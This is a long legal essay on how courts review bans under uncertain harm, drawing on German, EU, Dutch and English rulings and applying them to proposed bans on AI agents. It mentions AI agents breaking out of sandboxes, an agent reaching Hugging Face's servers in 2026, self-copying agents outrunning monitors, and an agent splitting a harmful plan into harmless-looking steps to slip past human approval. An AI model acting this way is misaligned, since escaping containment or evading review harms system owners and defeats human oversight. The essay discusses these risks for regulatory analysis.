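A legislature's freedom to make that choice depends on how closely courts check its facts. Borowski distinguishes three intensities of review, which go back to a ruling of the German court. In an intensive review, the court decides for itself whether the balance is right. In a plausibility review, it asks only whether the balance is defensible, and in the weakest form, only whether it is evidently wrong. Under the two weaker forms, a court can uphold a statute, such as a ban on AI agents, even if the judges would have struck the balance differently.

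There are reasons to review a ban on AI agents both strictly and leniently. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, a state that seriously interferes with rights may not simply interpret uncertain facts against the people whose rights it restricts. But if the state wants to protect important constitutional interests and can't obtain reliable knowledge, the court checks only whether the state's forecast was tenable. Human life is such an interest, so a parliament that had heard the available experts and still could not tell how dangerous the agents were would have a good chance of a lenient review, at least at first.

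The longer a measure lasts, the less the legislature may rely on its original forecast if it could have obtained better findings. The pandemic rules were in force for about ten weeks, and a public health institute collected data throughout. A permanent ban on AI agents would be more vulnerable to challenge, especially if the state funded no research. A ban only on selling the agents would let researchers keep testing them, but a ban on building them could make some of the missing findings impossible to obtain. The state could then argue that its original forecast is still the best available.

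The court also ruled that extensive curfews are permissible only in extreme danger. A plausible danger therefore does not justify every restriction, even when the court is lenient about the facts.

European Union law can be even more lenient. In 1988 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned the use of five hormones in livestock. Manufacturers and others claimed to have scientific evidence that the hormones were safe. In *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), usually called Fedesa, the European Court of Justice upheld the ban without checking this claim. It was enough that national authorities disagreed about the dangers.

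The opponents of the ban attacked it at three steps of the test:

- Suitability: the ban was impossible to enforce and would create a dangerous black market. The court replied that authorities had other means of control than testing meat, and that allowing only natural hormones would not obviously prevent a black market either.
- Necessity: information and advice could calm consumers' fears. The court held that the Council was entitled to consider information and labelling insufficient, given the needs of health protection and of trade between countries with different rules.
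- Balancing: traders would lose a great deal of money. The court held that the aims were important enough to justify even substantial losses.

At each step the judges looked only for a clear mistake. The court explained that an agricultural policy measure is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, because the treaty gives the Council political responsibility for that policy. By that standard, an EU ban on a class of AI agents would be hard to overturn if experts disagreed about the danger. But Fedesa is an imperfect precedent, because the hormone ban also removed trade barriers, so its justification did not depend on the health risk alone, and because a court might review a ban on software more closely than a rule about farming. Later rulings on feed additives and nuclear reactors are closer to the problem of unmeasured harm.

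Canada's Supreme Court accepts a "reasoned apprehension of harm" where social science is inconclusive. It used this standard in *Harper v Canada* (2004), when it upheld limits on outside groups' spending on election advertising. The legislature needs reasons to expect the harm, but not scientific proof of it. For AI agents, a bare assertion of danger would not be enough, but sufficient reasons might include documented break-ins during tests and an explanation of how similar behaviour could do greater damage in use.

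### The judgement behind the numbers

Some critics object to balancing as such. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that it has no rational standards, so judges weigh either arbitrarily or out of habit. The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink considers its results ultimately subjective. Alexy answers with cases in which judges gave reasons for how serious the interference was on each side. In one, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic army officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It found "born murderer" a moderate insult at most, because the magazine had given many people similar joke names, but it found "cripple" humiliating and therefore serious. The officer could claim damages only for "cripple".

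The case shows that judges can argue rationally about whether a harm is moderate or serious, but not that a serious harm is exactly twice as weighty as a moderate one. The AI example depends on that ratio. If the three classes had the values 1, 2 and 3, the licence would score 2 / (3 × 1/2), or about 1.3, and fail. With 1, 3 and 9, it would score about 0.7 and pass outright. Alexy doubles the values because, he argues, the force of a right grows disproportionately as the interference becomes more severe. This counts against 1, 2 and 3, but it supports 1, 3 and 9 just as well as 1, 2 and 4.

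The formula can also hide a choice when someone works backwards from a verdict. In his 2003 paper, Alexy infers from the court's decision to uphold the cannabis ban that the ban was at most a moderate interference, although it was a criminal prohibition. He classes a total ban on tobacco products as a serious interference. The difference may be due to the different freedoms the two bans affect, but the arithmetic does not explain it. If a court upheld a ban on AI agents, a lawyer could likewise infer that the ban was at most a moderate interference.

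Alexy replies that the real premises are judgements about severity, importance and reliability, and that the numbers only illustrate how they fit together. He rejects any continuous scale from 0 to 1 because legal distinctions are too crude for it. Borowski agrees that the formula cannot justify a conclusion by itself, because someone has to argue for each value. *Il ruolo dei principi formali nell’equilibrio dei diritti fondamentali* still warns that Alexy's account could become a "rigid, artificial, and excessively refined rationalization". The nine-step calculations support that worry, because a court could reach either result on the ban by choosing how finely to grade the evidence.

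Borowski adds in *On Apples and Oranges* that criticism of balancing has practical force only if there is a convincing alternative. A judge who refuses to use numbers still has to decide whether a possible catastrophe justifies the developer's loss. The formula can at least help locate a disagreement. If the developer and the government agree that a catastrophe would be worse than the ban and differ only on whether it is plausible, more testing of the agent could help. Testing will not resolve a dispute over how much a plausible catastrophe should count.

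## Two court rulings on uncertain harm

Courts in Germany and the European Union have ruled on what a state may do about products whose harm nobody could measure, and both sided with the state. In Germany, a farmer asked a court to stop a nuclear reactor because nobody could rule out an accident. The court had to consider how much safety a state must demand before it permits something. In the European Union, the drug company Pfizer asked a court to lift a ban on an antibiotic because nobody had proved that it endangered people. That case was about how much evidence of danger a state needs before it bans something.

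### Permission without absolute safety

A fast-breeder reactor turns uranium into plutonium and so produces more fuel than it uses. In December 1972 German authorities issued the first partial permit for building one at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology with such serious consequences, and referred the question to the constitutional court.

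The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. This wording survived in the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges compared three standards that a law on technical safety can use:

- Generally recognised technical rules: a court only has to find out what most practitioners think, but the rules lag behind new technology.
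- The state of the art: this is more current, but it is harder for a court to establish because it does not depend on general recognition.
- Existing scientific knowledge: this is the most demanding standard, because regulators have to keep up with research.

The judges thought that rigid safety rules, if anyone could write them at all, would make people less safe, because the rules would stay the same while knowledge of the dangers grew. A fixed limit on the computing power used to train an AI model has the same weakness. But under the flexible standard, officials, and later judges, have to decide what is safe enough in each case.

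The farmer's side could point out that nobody could promise the reactor would never have an accident. The court replied that the Act permits a licence even if authorities cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty, because human knowledge is always somewhat uncertain. In an often-cited passage, the judges added that a legislature obliged to exclude every danger would have to forbid almost all technology, so estimates based on "practical reason" have to be enough. If experts can practically rule out an accident, given the current state of science and technology, the remaining doubt is a residual risk that everyone must accept.

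The legal scholar Robert Rybski writes that the court has applied this concept consistently since 1978, although it is controversial. One reason is that the people who bear the residual risk have not agreed to it. The farmer next to the reactor bears more of that risk than someone in Munich, but both get the same electricity.

The court gave no figure for the probability of an accident that the state may accept. It required that probability to be as low as possible, and lower still when the possible damage is more serious. The state may therefore accept a somewhat higher probability of a leak that stays inside one building than of one that makes a town uninhabitable. Under this rule, more severe dangers require better evidence, whereas Alexy's formula requires better evidence for more severe restrictions.

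Residual risk is the doubt that remains after experts have applied the available knowledge and the operator has taken the precautions that follow from it. A developer who has never tested whether an agent can leave its test environment cannot describe a break-out as a residual risk, because the doubt comes from the lack of testing rather than from the limits of human knowledge.

### When the necessary precaution does not exist

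The court also said that if a precaution is scientifically necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence. The state may require precautions beyond what is currently technically feasible, so an operator cannot get a licence by showing that nobody else could have done better.

This rule would be strict for AI. Suppose an agent is so capable that only reliable containment would keep it off other people's servers, and no existing method is reliable. A developer could use the best available sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software, and still be refused permission until someone found a method that worked. Because the refusal would end at that point, the rule requires prior approval and is not an outright ban, even if the wait is long.

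The ruling was more lenient about dangers further in the future. The appeal court had worried about a whole economy based on plutonium and the restrictions on freedom that might be necessary to guard it. The constitutional judges answered that Kalkar was only a prototype, which would help parliament prepare a decision on industrial use in the 1990s at the earliest. They said that nobody could yet know whether breeder technology would prove useful or harmful, and that they had no legal criteria for replacing parliament's view with their own. But they required parliament to watch for the dangers and act if they became probable.

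This reasoning assumes that a prototype is less dangerous than the finished product. A single reactor stays in one place and the authorities can stop after building it, but an AI prototype can reach other people's computers while its developer is still testing it, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. A court therefore could not simply assume that an experimental agent leaves the larger decision open.

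The builders finished the reactor in the mid-1980s, but it never produced electricity. The state government withheld the last permit, and in March 1991 the federal government announced the end of the project, which had cost about 7 billion marks. The constitutional court had ruled only that the law was valid, which did not give anyone a right to run this reactor. Because the authorities issued permits in stages, most of the money had been spent before they decided whether the reactor could operate. An AI developer that trains a very expensive model before the regulator has decided on its use takes the same risk, and it will press hard for permission afterwards.

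### What was known about virginiamycin

Farmers used the antibiotic virginiamycin for more than thirty years to make poultry, pigs and calves grow faster on less feed, rather than to treat disease. In December 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers withdrew permission to use it in animal feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban, and the court gave its judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002).

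The worry was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would then stop working. Doctors seldom used these medicines, and one of them, Synercid, was not yet approved in the EU. But the medicines might become the last resort against hospital infections that no longer responded to vancomycin, the main treatment, and the ministers were protecting that future use.

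The evidence was good at the start of this chain and poor at the end:

| Step towards harm | What researchers knew in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Feeding virginiamycin makes bacteria in animals resistant | They had observed some resistance in treated animals |
| The bacteria also resist related human medicines | A Danish state laboratory had reported this cross-resistance |
| The resistance passes to bacteria in people | They had found the same resistance gene in bacteria from animals and from hospital patients in France, but had not proved that it had passed from animals to people |
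| The medicines stop working in patients | They had not seen it happen, even in France, where doctors had used a related drug for thirty years |

Denmark banned the additive in January 1998 based on its laboratory's report. But according to the report, there was no serious risk at that time because Danish doctors did not use the related medicines.

The European Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition for advice. In July 1998 the committee replied that Denmark had presented no new evidence of resistance passing from animals to people, and that its data did not justify urgent measures. The committee shared the general concern about resistance genes in animals, but said nobody could assess the danger fully without figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people and how much this matters compared with all other uses of antibiotics. It was firmly convinced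 that no harm would occur during such an assessment, and said monitoring would detect any significant increase in resistance in the meantime.

Denmark then submitted a new experiment, in which the resistance gene passed between bacteria in the guts of laboratory rats. The committee found that this added nothing new. Several other bodies were more worried, and some, including the World Health Organisation, had recommended an immediate or gradual end to the use of antibiotics to promote growth. Most experts agreed that the main cause of resistance was the overuse of antibiotics in human medicine.

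The Council banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics and left another four on the market. The Commission had to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000, based on new research and a monitoring programme. The ban would stay in force unless the review led to a change, so it was not a moratorium.

### More than a conjecture

Both sides accepted that nobody can prove a product is completely free of risk. Pfizer argued that authorities should therefore have to show that harm was probable, and that society should accept very small risks in return for a product's benefits. The Council's side argued that once new evidence points to a danger, a producer must be able to show that its product is still safe enough.

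The Court of First Instance took a position between the two. The authorities did not have to wait for the harm to occur, or for full proof of it or its seriousness. But they could not rely on a purely hypothetical risk, which the judges described as "mere conjecture" without scientific verification. The available data had to provide sufficient evidence that the risk existed, even if they did not prove it conclusively. The authorities had to show that they had such data and had assessed them as thoroughly as possible.

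For the judges, a risk thus had to be more than conceivable, but it did not have to be measurable. They had good reason to exclude conjecture, since a state that could act on any conceivable harm could ban any product. They considered acting on conjecture especially inappropriate for feed additives, because these already needed approval before sale.

How much risk to accept is a political decision. The judges allowed the authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm would be, whether it was reversible, whether it might appear only later, and how concrete the evidence was. They noted that the EU must ensure a high level of health protection, but not the highest that is technically possible. German nuclear law is stricter because it requires the best possible protection.

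### Expert advice and milder measures

The scientific committee's opinion was the biggest obstacle for the Council. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) reprints the court's summary of how the Council overcame it. Authorities must normally consult the competent scientific committee, even if no statute requires it. They do not have to follow its advice, because scientists do not bear political responsibility for a ban. If they depart from it, they must have examined all the relevant aspects carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasons. The judges also required them to explain their decision at a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's.

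The Council met these conditions because it disagreed with the committee less than it seems. Both accepted that the resistance gene existed and that a full assessment was not yet possible. The committee took this to mean that there was time for more research, while the Council decided to remove the additive first. Which of them was right depends partly on how bad it would be to lose a medicine of last resort, which is not a question for specialists in animal nutrition.

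Pfizer proposed a milder alternative, much like the committee's plan, of leaving the product on sale and watching for resistance. The judges held that an authority may either wait for better research or act on the evidence it has. A full assessment can take years, and the precautionary principle would be useless if authorities always had to wait for one. The Council could withdraw the additive while continuing the research. Farmers did not strictly need antibiotics to promote growth in their animals, although other methods might cost more. Protecting health could justify substantial losses for a company.

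The judges did not ask the Council to prove that monitoring would fail. That might be too generous to the state when a harm is slow and reversible, but monitoring detects resistance only once it has started to spread, and a medicine that has lost its effect may not regain it. An AI agent that can copy itself to other machines poses the same problem, because by the time a monitor detects the first copy, it may be too late to find the rest.

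The court went further in a companion case brought by Alpharma, a producer of bacitracin zinc. Alpharma complained that nobody had asked the committee about its product. The judges still upheld the ban, because research on related antibiotics was available and the Council was entitled to exclude every additive that doctors also used as a medicine. An authority can therefore ban a class of products without separate evidence on each one, as long as the evidence concerns the property that defines the class.

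The companies had also asked the court to suspend the ban while the case was pending. The Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999) reports that the court's president refused because economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health. Pfizer sued in January 1999 and lost in September 2002, so its product was off the European market for most of that time.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the judges had been strict enough. A case note, *Precautionary Principle*, finds that they left the authorities some discretion but reviewed the decision thoroughly enough to prevent abuse. Forrester and Hanekamp (2006), in *Precaution, Science and Jurisprudence*, suggest that policymakers only appear to defer to scientists, while policy determines their final assessment of the risk. Forrester had represented Pfizer in the case, but the objection has some force. If ministers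 may choose both how much risk is tolerable and which experts to believe, a court can check little except their reasoning. A later risk assessment in the United States did not firmly establish whether using these antibiotics in animals contributed to resistance in people. The EU nevertheless ended the use of all antibiotics for growth in 2006.

### The costs of acting and of waiting

Two pesticide rulings from May 2018 show where judges do intervene. In 2013 the Commission had restricted four insecticides to protect bees. Three were neonicotinoids, which Bayer and Syngenta defended in court. The fourth was fipronil, made by BASF.

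BASF won on most points in *BASF Agro v Commission*. The General Court annulled the restrictions on fipronil because the Commission had not assessed the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, although it had undertaken to do so in a 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. An authority can't judge whether a measure is worth its costs without knowing what they are, and the judges treated the duty to assess a measure's effects as part of proportionality.

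Bayer and Syngenta lost. For the neonicotinoids, the Commission had considered the likely effects on farming and the environment, and the court did not require a particular format or level of detail. The Commission also needed only solid evidence that reasonably raised doubts about the substances' safety, not conclusive proof of harm to bees. Bayer appealed, and the European Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in May 2021.

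The difference between the two outcomes was a matter of procedure. The judges did not find that fipronil was safer for bees than the neonicotinoids. For a restriction under uncertainty, the EU rulings together require an authority to do the following:

1. Decide how much risk is unacceptable, given how serious and how reversible the harm would be.
2. Have scientists assess the danger as thoroughly as the available data and time allow.
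3. Act only if the data support a real risk, and explain any departure from the scientists' advice.
4. Compare the costs and benefits of the measure with those of doing nothing.
5. Review the measure as knowledge grows.

A government that banned long-running AI agents based only on an open letter would fail at the second and fourth steps. It could lose in court even if the agents were as dangerous as the letter claimed. It might win if it first asked independent evaluators to test several agents, estimated what businesses would lose, and set a date to review the ban. When the danger is urgent, the scientific assessment only has to be as thorough as time allows.

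### From antibiotics to AI agents

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law article that cites EU case law on the precedence of public health, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that states are obliged, not just permitted, to restrict dangerous AI. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combine it with states' duty to protect life under human rights law. They conclude that, since AI might cause human extinction, a lack of scientific certainty cannot excuse a failure to regulate it.

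The article concedes that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction and that most of the experts who warn of it do not consider it high. It argues that the risk cannot be dismissed because it is unclear. That argument by itself would not satisfy the judges in Pfizer. The article describes the risk as "non-zero", but the same is true of the risk from every antibiotic and household appliance. It also cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that informed people are worried, but the reports behind the antibiotic ban were stronger evidence because they drew on research into bacteria, genes and animals.

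Evidence of that kind now exists for some AI systems. The break-in at Hugging Face actually happened, and investigators could examine the servers. A ban on agents with open internet access could rely on that evidence and on tests that reproduce the behaviour. The analogy with antibiotics still has weak points, because an AI agent has no dose, nobody has a model of how its behaviour leads to large-scale harm, and the product keeps changing.

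The least important difference is that an AI agent has no dose. A regulator can lower the dose of a feed additive, measured in milligrams per kilogram, before banning it. An agent has no such unit, although Osogami's limit on the number of consecutive actions is an attempt to create one. But the Council had no figures on how the dose affected the transfer of resistance to people, and the court still upheld its ban. The lack of a dose mainly hurts the developer, who cannot show that less autonomy would be safe.

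Exposure is a more serious difficulty. In Pfizer, scientists could trace the path from feed to gut to hospital and study each step separately, though they had not finished studying the last ones. An AI agent attacking a hospital's computers might leave its sandbox, find a weakness, take control of the system and disable the backups. Testers can examine each step, and incidents have already confirmed the first three. A path to human extinction has many more steps, and for some of them nobody knows what to test. The reasoning in Pfizer therefore supports restricting agents' internet access much better than it supports banning all advanced AI.

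Under Kalkar, where a law requires a licence, the developer has to show that experts can practically exclude the harm. Engineers can do this for a reactor by listing the ways it could fail and calculating how likely each one is. For an AI agent that chooses its own methods, nobody can be sure the list is complete. Under a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, the authority would have to refuse the licence, even though the evidence might be too weak to justify a ban under Pfizer. The outcome could therefore depend on whether the legislature had introduced a licence requirement before the dispute arose.

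AI models change quickly, which causes problems for both sides. Virginiamycin was the same substance in 1998 as it had been thirty years earlier, so old studies still applied. A developer may replace an AI model several times before a court decides a case like Pfizer's, which took more than three and a half years. The judges would then be ruling on evidence about a model that nobody sells any more. If the court refused to suspend the ban at the start, it would in practice have decided the case for that model.

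A regulator can avoid this problem by banning a class of systems, as the Council did with bacitracin zinc. The members of the class must share the property that makes them dangerous, which for antibiotics was a link to human medicine. "Agents that run for days with open access to the internet" could be a suitable class, because both features give an agent more opportunities to do harm, whatever model it uses. "Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power" is a weaker candidate, since a newer model may be equally capable with less. Even a well-chosen class needs regular review, because a new containment method could make some of its members safe.

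Finally, the ban on virginiamycin made farm animals grow a little more slowly, whereas a ban on AI agents could take away software that finds security holes before criminals do or speeds up medical research. After the fipronil ruling, a European regulator would have to include such losses in its assessment, even though its estimates of the benefits would be as rough as its estimates of the danger.

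## Courts on opaque algorithms in policing and welfare

A court upheld the EU's ban on virginiamycin because researchers had traced part of the path from animal feed to hospital patients. Judges have also restricted algorithms because nobody could check how they worked, even though nobody had shown that they did any harm. States used these algorithms to flag air passengers, possible criminals and people who might be cheating the welfare system.

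### Screening air passengers

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to hand over booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the European Union, including contact and payment details. A unit in each member state then looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime but whom nobody suspected before:

1. A computer compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, or with criteria that the unit has set in advance.
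2. If the computer finds a match, a member of staff reviews it individually.
3. If the review confirms the match, the unit passes it on to the police or another authority, which may not act against the passenger on the strength of the automated match alone.

A Belgian human rights group challenged the system in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The Court of Justice of the European Union, which had upheld the hormone ban, let the directive stand. *Case C-817/19* (2023), a note on the judgment, explains that the court nevertheless strictly limited how member states may apply the directive.

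In paragraph 194 of the judgment, the court excluded self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review", because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. For example, a unit might flag everyone who pays cash for a one-way ticket on the day before the flight, whereas a self-learning system could work out its own criteria from earlier cases and keep adjusting how much each one counts.

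Paragraph 195 adds a reason that does not depend on the directive's wording. Because AI is opaque, it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged someone. An officer reviewing a match under the cash-ticket rule can see that the passenger was rushing to a funeral, but if the program gives only a score, the officer has nothing to check. A passenger may suspect the program flagged her because of her ethnic origin, but neither she nor the judge can establish which features produced the match. The court concluded that such technology might deprive people of their right to an effective judicial remedy.

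The judges noted that the existing screening had a "fairly substantial margin of error" and accepted it on condition that a person reviews every match. They did not consider whether a self-learning system would make more mistakes than fixed criteria, so a member state could not justify such a system by proving that it was more accurate. The state would have to use criteria that people had set and could explain.

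The court applied a strict necessity test to the directive as a whole, but it did not weigh the benefits of machine learning against the harm to passengers. Its ruling bans the technique for a single use. EU legislators could remove the word "pre-determined", but they would still have to ensure that passengers can challenge a match.

### How much machine learning the ruling excludes

Lawyers disagree about how far the exclusion goes. The digital rights group Access Now reads it as prohibiting self-learning systems in any step that leads to automated profiling of passengers. An essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) calls paragraph 194 ambiguous and reads it as allowing machine learning to set the criteria, but only under very strict conditions. According to another Verfassungsblog essay, self-learning algorithms are excluded only as long as people cannot understand their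 output.

The two paragraphs object to different properties. Paragraph 194 is about systems that change themselves, and paragraph 195 is about systems that nobody can understand. A system can have either property without the other:

| System | Changes its own criteria without review? | Can people see why it flagged someone? | Position under the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of rules that software found in old cases and officials approved | No | Yes | Probably allowed |
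| Large neural network that stays fixed after training | No | No | Disputed |
| Points score that adjusts its own weights every night | Yes | Yes | Excluded by paragraph 194 |
| Large neural network that keeps learning in use | Yes | No | Excluded by paragraph 194, with the added objection in paragraph 195 |

The dispute matters most for fixed neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no officer could interpret. They fall outside the wording of paragraph 194 because they do not modify themselves. But a passenger flagged by a fixed network is no better able to challenge the match than one flagged by a network that modifies itself, so the reasoning in paragraph 195 also counts against fixed networks.

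The court's ruling might exclude even the short list of rules. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* interprets the ruling as limiting how self-learning algorithms may be used to develop the criteria, and software found these rules that way. But excluding them would be hard to justify, since officials have approved every rule and a judge can read them. Another essay on Verfassungsblog agrees that the ruling's scope is debatable but says the court clearly insists on meaningful human intervention.

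### Police data analysis in Germany

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned much wider powers. In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Palantir software that connects previously separate police databases. Its parliament passed a law for the software the following year, and Hamburg adopted a very similar law in 2019 but had not yet used it. The laws let police analyse stored personal data to avert a danger, or as a precaution against serious crimes before any specific danger existed. Hesse's police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them precautionary. The data covered suspects, witnesses, people who had been in traffic accidents and people who had filed complaints.

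According to *Artificial intelligence in court*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, Hesse used only an ordinary algorithm, but its law was worded so broadly that police could also have used AI. The judges assessed what the law allowed, and held that it made no difference whether the police intended to use all their powers or whether the technology was good enough yet. Hamburg's legislators had tried to exclude self-learning algorithms by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the court found no significant difference between the two terms.

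Police officers traditionally search with profiles that draw on their knowledge of crime. The court explained that self-learning systems can refine these profiles, create new ones and combine them, until the results have little to do with what people originally programmed. Citing the EU ruling on air passengers, it warned that the results become increasingly hard to scrutinise and that state oversight could become impossible. Police may therefore use such systems only with special procedural safeguards. The court did not say which safeguards would be enough, because the complaints on that point were inadmissible.

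The court counted opacity among the factors that make an interference with people's rights more severe, along with a high error rate, a risk of discrimination and the amount of personal information the software can generate. If the interference is serious, police may use the analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, from an identifiable danger. Specific facts, rather than general experience of crime alone, must indicate what type of incident might occur, that it will occur in the foreseeable future, and who is likely to be involved.

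A parliament that wants to let the police act earlier must make the interference milder by limiting the data and the methods. The statute itself must then rule out self-learning systems and restrict automation. It could, for example, cap the number of matching steps the software may perform before a person intervenes, which resembles Osogami's proposed limit on an agent's consecutive actions.

Alexy's formula gives the same pattern. Suppose that an analysis with unrestricted methods is a serious interference, that the crime it might prevent is equally serious, and that the abstract weights are equal:

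- If the danger is only plausible, the result is 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2, and the power is disproportionate.
- If specific facts make the danger certain enough to count as reliable, the result is 4 / (4 × 1) = 1, and the legislature may grant the power.
- If the statute restricts the methods so much that the interference is only moderate, the result for a plausible danger is 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, and the legislature may grant the power too.

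In a proportionality test, opacity makes an algorithm's intrusion on rights more serious and doubt about the crime weakens the justification for using it, so both favour the people whose data the police want to analyse.

The precautionary powers failed at the balancing step because they permitted serious interference without an identifiable danger. To keep them, the two states would have needed to write into their statutes either a requirement of identifiable danger or a restriction to much narrower methods. Hesse's police examined individual cases before using the software, but this was not enough, because they did not check for an identifiable danger and no statute set out how they had to examine the cases.

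The ruling was against particular legal provisions, not the software. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse's stay in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict interim conditions. For each analysis, police had to explain in writing which facts made them suspect a particularly serious crime and why they expected similar crimes that would endanger people or the state. The ruling did not affect the power to use the platform against an existing danger.

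Other states with similar plans used the ruling as a guide for drafting their laws. Euro Security (2023) reports that Bavaria's interior minister responded by announcing a statutory basis for VeRA, his police force's analysis system. He also promised to tell parliament the results of a source-code review by a Fraunhofer research institute. Such a review can show what programmers wrote, but it would reveal much less about a self-learning system, whose criteria come from its training.

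### A secret model for welfare fraud

Opacity does not require advanced technology. SyRI ("system risk indication") was a legal instrument that let Dutch authorities combine data to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Hague District Court (2020) had to decide whether the legislation behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

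The government described the system as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies between existing records. Each risk indicator was worth points, with more for rarer indicators, and a total above a set threshold produced a potential match. One example in the legislative papers was a person who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles within a short time. After further analysis, officials could file a risk report, which stayed in a register for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

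The government kept the model and its indicators secret, even from the court, because people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not assess whether the government's description of the model was correct. They accepted that the government was not using deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) at the time, but the legislation did not rule it out.

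The legislation passed the earlier steps of the test. Fraud was a serious problem, which the government put at 153 million euros for social security alone. The court did not require proof in advance that SyRI would reduce it. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had been ineffective, but the court did not find the system unsuitable for that reason.

The SyRI legislation failed because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. It let authorities use 17 categories of data, which were so broad that the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. The claimants had not proven that this had happened, but the court could not tell whether the safeguards against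 it were adequate because nobody outside the government could inspect the model. It called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

The government would not necessarily have had to publish the model. The court wrote that it needed either insight into the indicators and the model or further legal safeguards to compensate, and it rejected a request to order disclosure. Among other gaps, it found that no independent third party reviewed a whole project before it started. The government would have had a better case for keeping the model from the public if such a reviewer had been able to inspect it in confidence.

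The judges ruled that the provisions specific to SyRI were not binding on the organisations that had sued and the people they represented. They left in place a more general provision on data sharing and did not find risk profiles unlawful in themselves. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

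The English Court of Appeal's 2020 ruling in *Bridges* concerned a gap in knowledge that is easier to close. A police force had used face recognition without checking whether the software was biased. It could have compared error rates across sexes and ethnic groups without understanding how the software recognised a face. The force needed to show that it had made such a check, so the ruling is an objection to deploying untested software rather than to face recognition itself.

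### Private developers have rights too

In all these cases, the state used the algorithm, and the people affected had rights against the state. The state had to justify interfering with those rights, so it lost when nobody could check the algorithm. If the state bans a private company from running an opaque AI agent, it must also justify the ban, which helps the company even though its agent may be just as opaque as the police software.

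In Alexy's formula, the opacity of a system used by police increases the numerator because it makes their interference more severe. When the state bans a private system, the numerator is instead the developer's loss, which does not depend on whether anyone understands the system. Doubt about the danger still reduces the denominator, and this now favours the developer.

The courts also expect more of a state that adopts new technology. The European Court of Human Rights' *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2025) opens with a passage from its 2008 judgment on police storage of fingerprints and DNA. The court held that a state that claims to be a technological pioneer has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The Hague judges applied this responsibility to SyRI even though the Dutch government claimed no pioneering role. A private developer may also be a pioneer,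 but under the convention the state has to justify restricting people's rights.

The German judges assessed the police by everything the law allowed them to do. For similar reasons, a court could not simply treat a private developer the same way. Police need a legal basis to interfere with people's rights, so a vague statute gives them more power, while a private company may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. If a court assumed that companies would use all of this freedom, almost any company with a capable AI model would look dangerous.

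Legislators can still place the burden of proof on private companies. EU data protection law, which the Hague judges took into account, bans fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with some exceptions. Like the German licence requirement for nuclear reactors, this rule is in place before any dispute begins, so a company that uses an algorithm to refuse loans can face a restriction without anyone proving that the algorithm is unfair.

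The EU court's reasoning about human review also matters at the necessity step. A developer might argue that a ban on its agent is unnecessary because a person could approve each action. If that person cannot understand the reasons for a proposed action, their approval may not be a real check, and the state can argue that this milder measure would not work. The state's argument is strongest when the agent makes judgements about people, because the reason for a decision, such as rejecting a job applicant, can be enough to make it wrongful.

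Understanding an agent's reasons matters less when the action itself reveals the danger. An engineer can refuse to let an agent delete a hospital's backups without knowing why it is trying to. But an agent may also spread a harmful plan over many steps that each look harmless, such as creating an account, copying a file and changing a setting. The engineer would then need to understand the plan to stop it, and approving the steps one by one would offer little protection.

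## How automated driving is permitted step by step

Driverless cars rely on neural networks that are about as hard to interpret as the systems the courts objected to. Regulators permit the cars anyway, because they can compare the cars' crashes with those of human drivers without understanding how the cars make decisions. They first allowed systems that could drive only in slow motorway traffic. Since then they have allowed higher speeds, more kinds of vehicle and, in some cities, cars with nobody at the wheel.

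### Lane keeping at 60 kilometres an hour

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without further commands from the driver. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. According to Future Transport News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed limit to 130km/h*, the regulation was the first binding international one on "Level 3" automation, in which the car drives itself under set conditions but a person must take over when asked.

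The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the negotiations on these rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* began with narrow operating limits:

- Speed: at most 60 km/h.
- Road: only roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.
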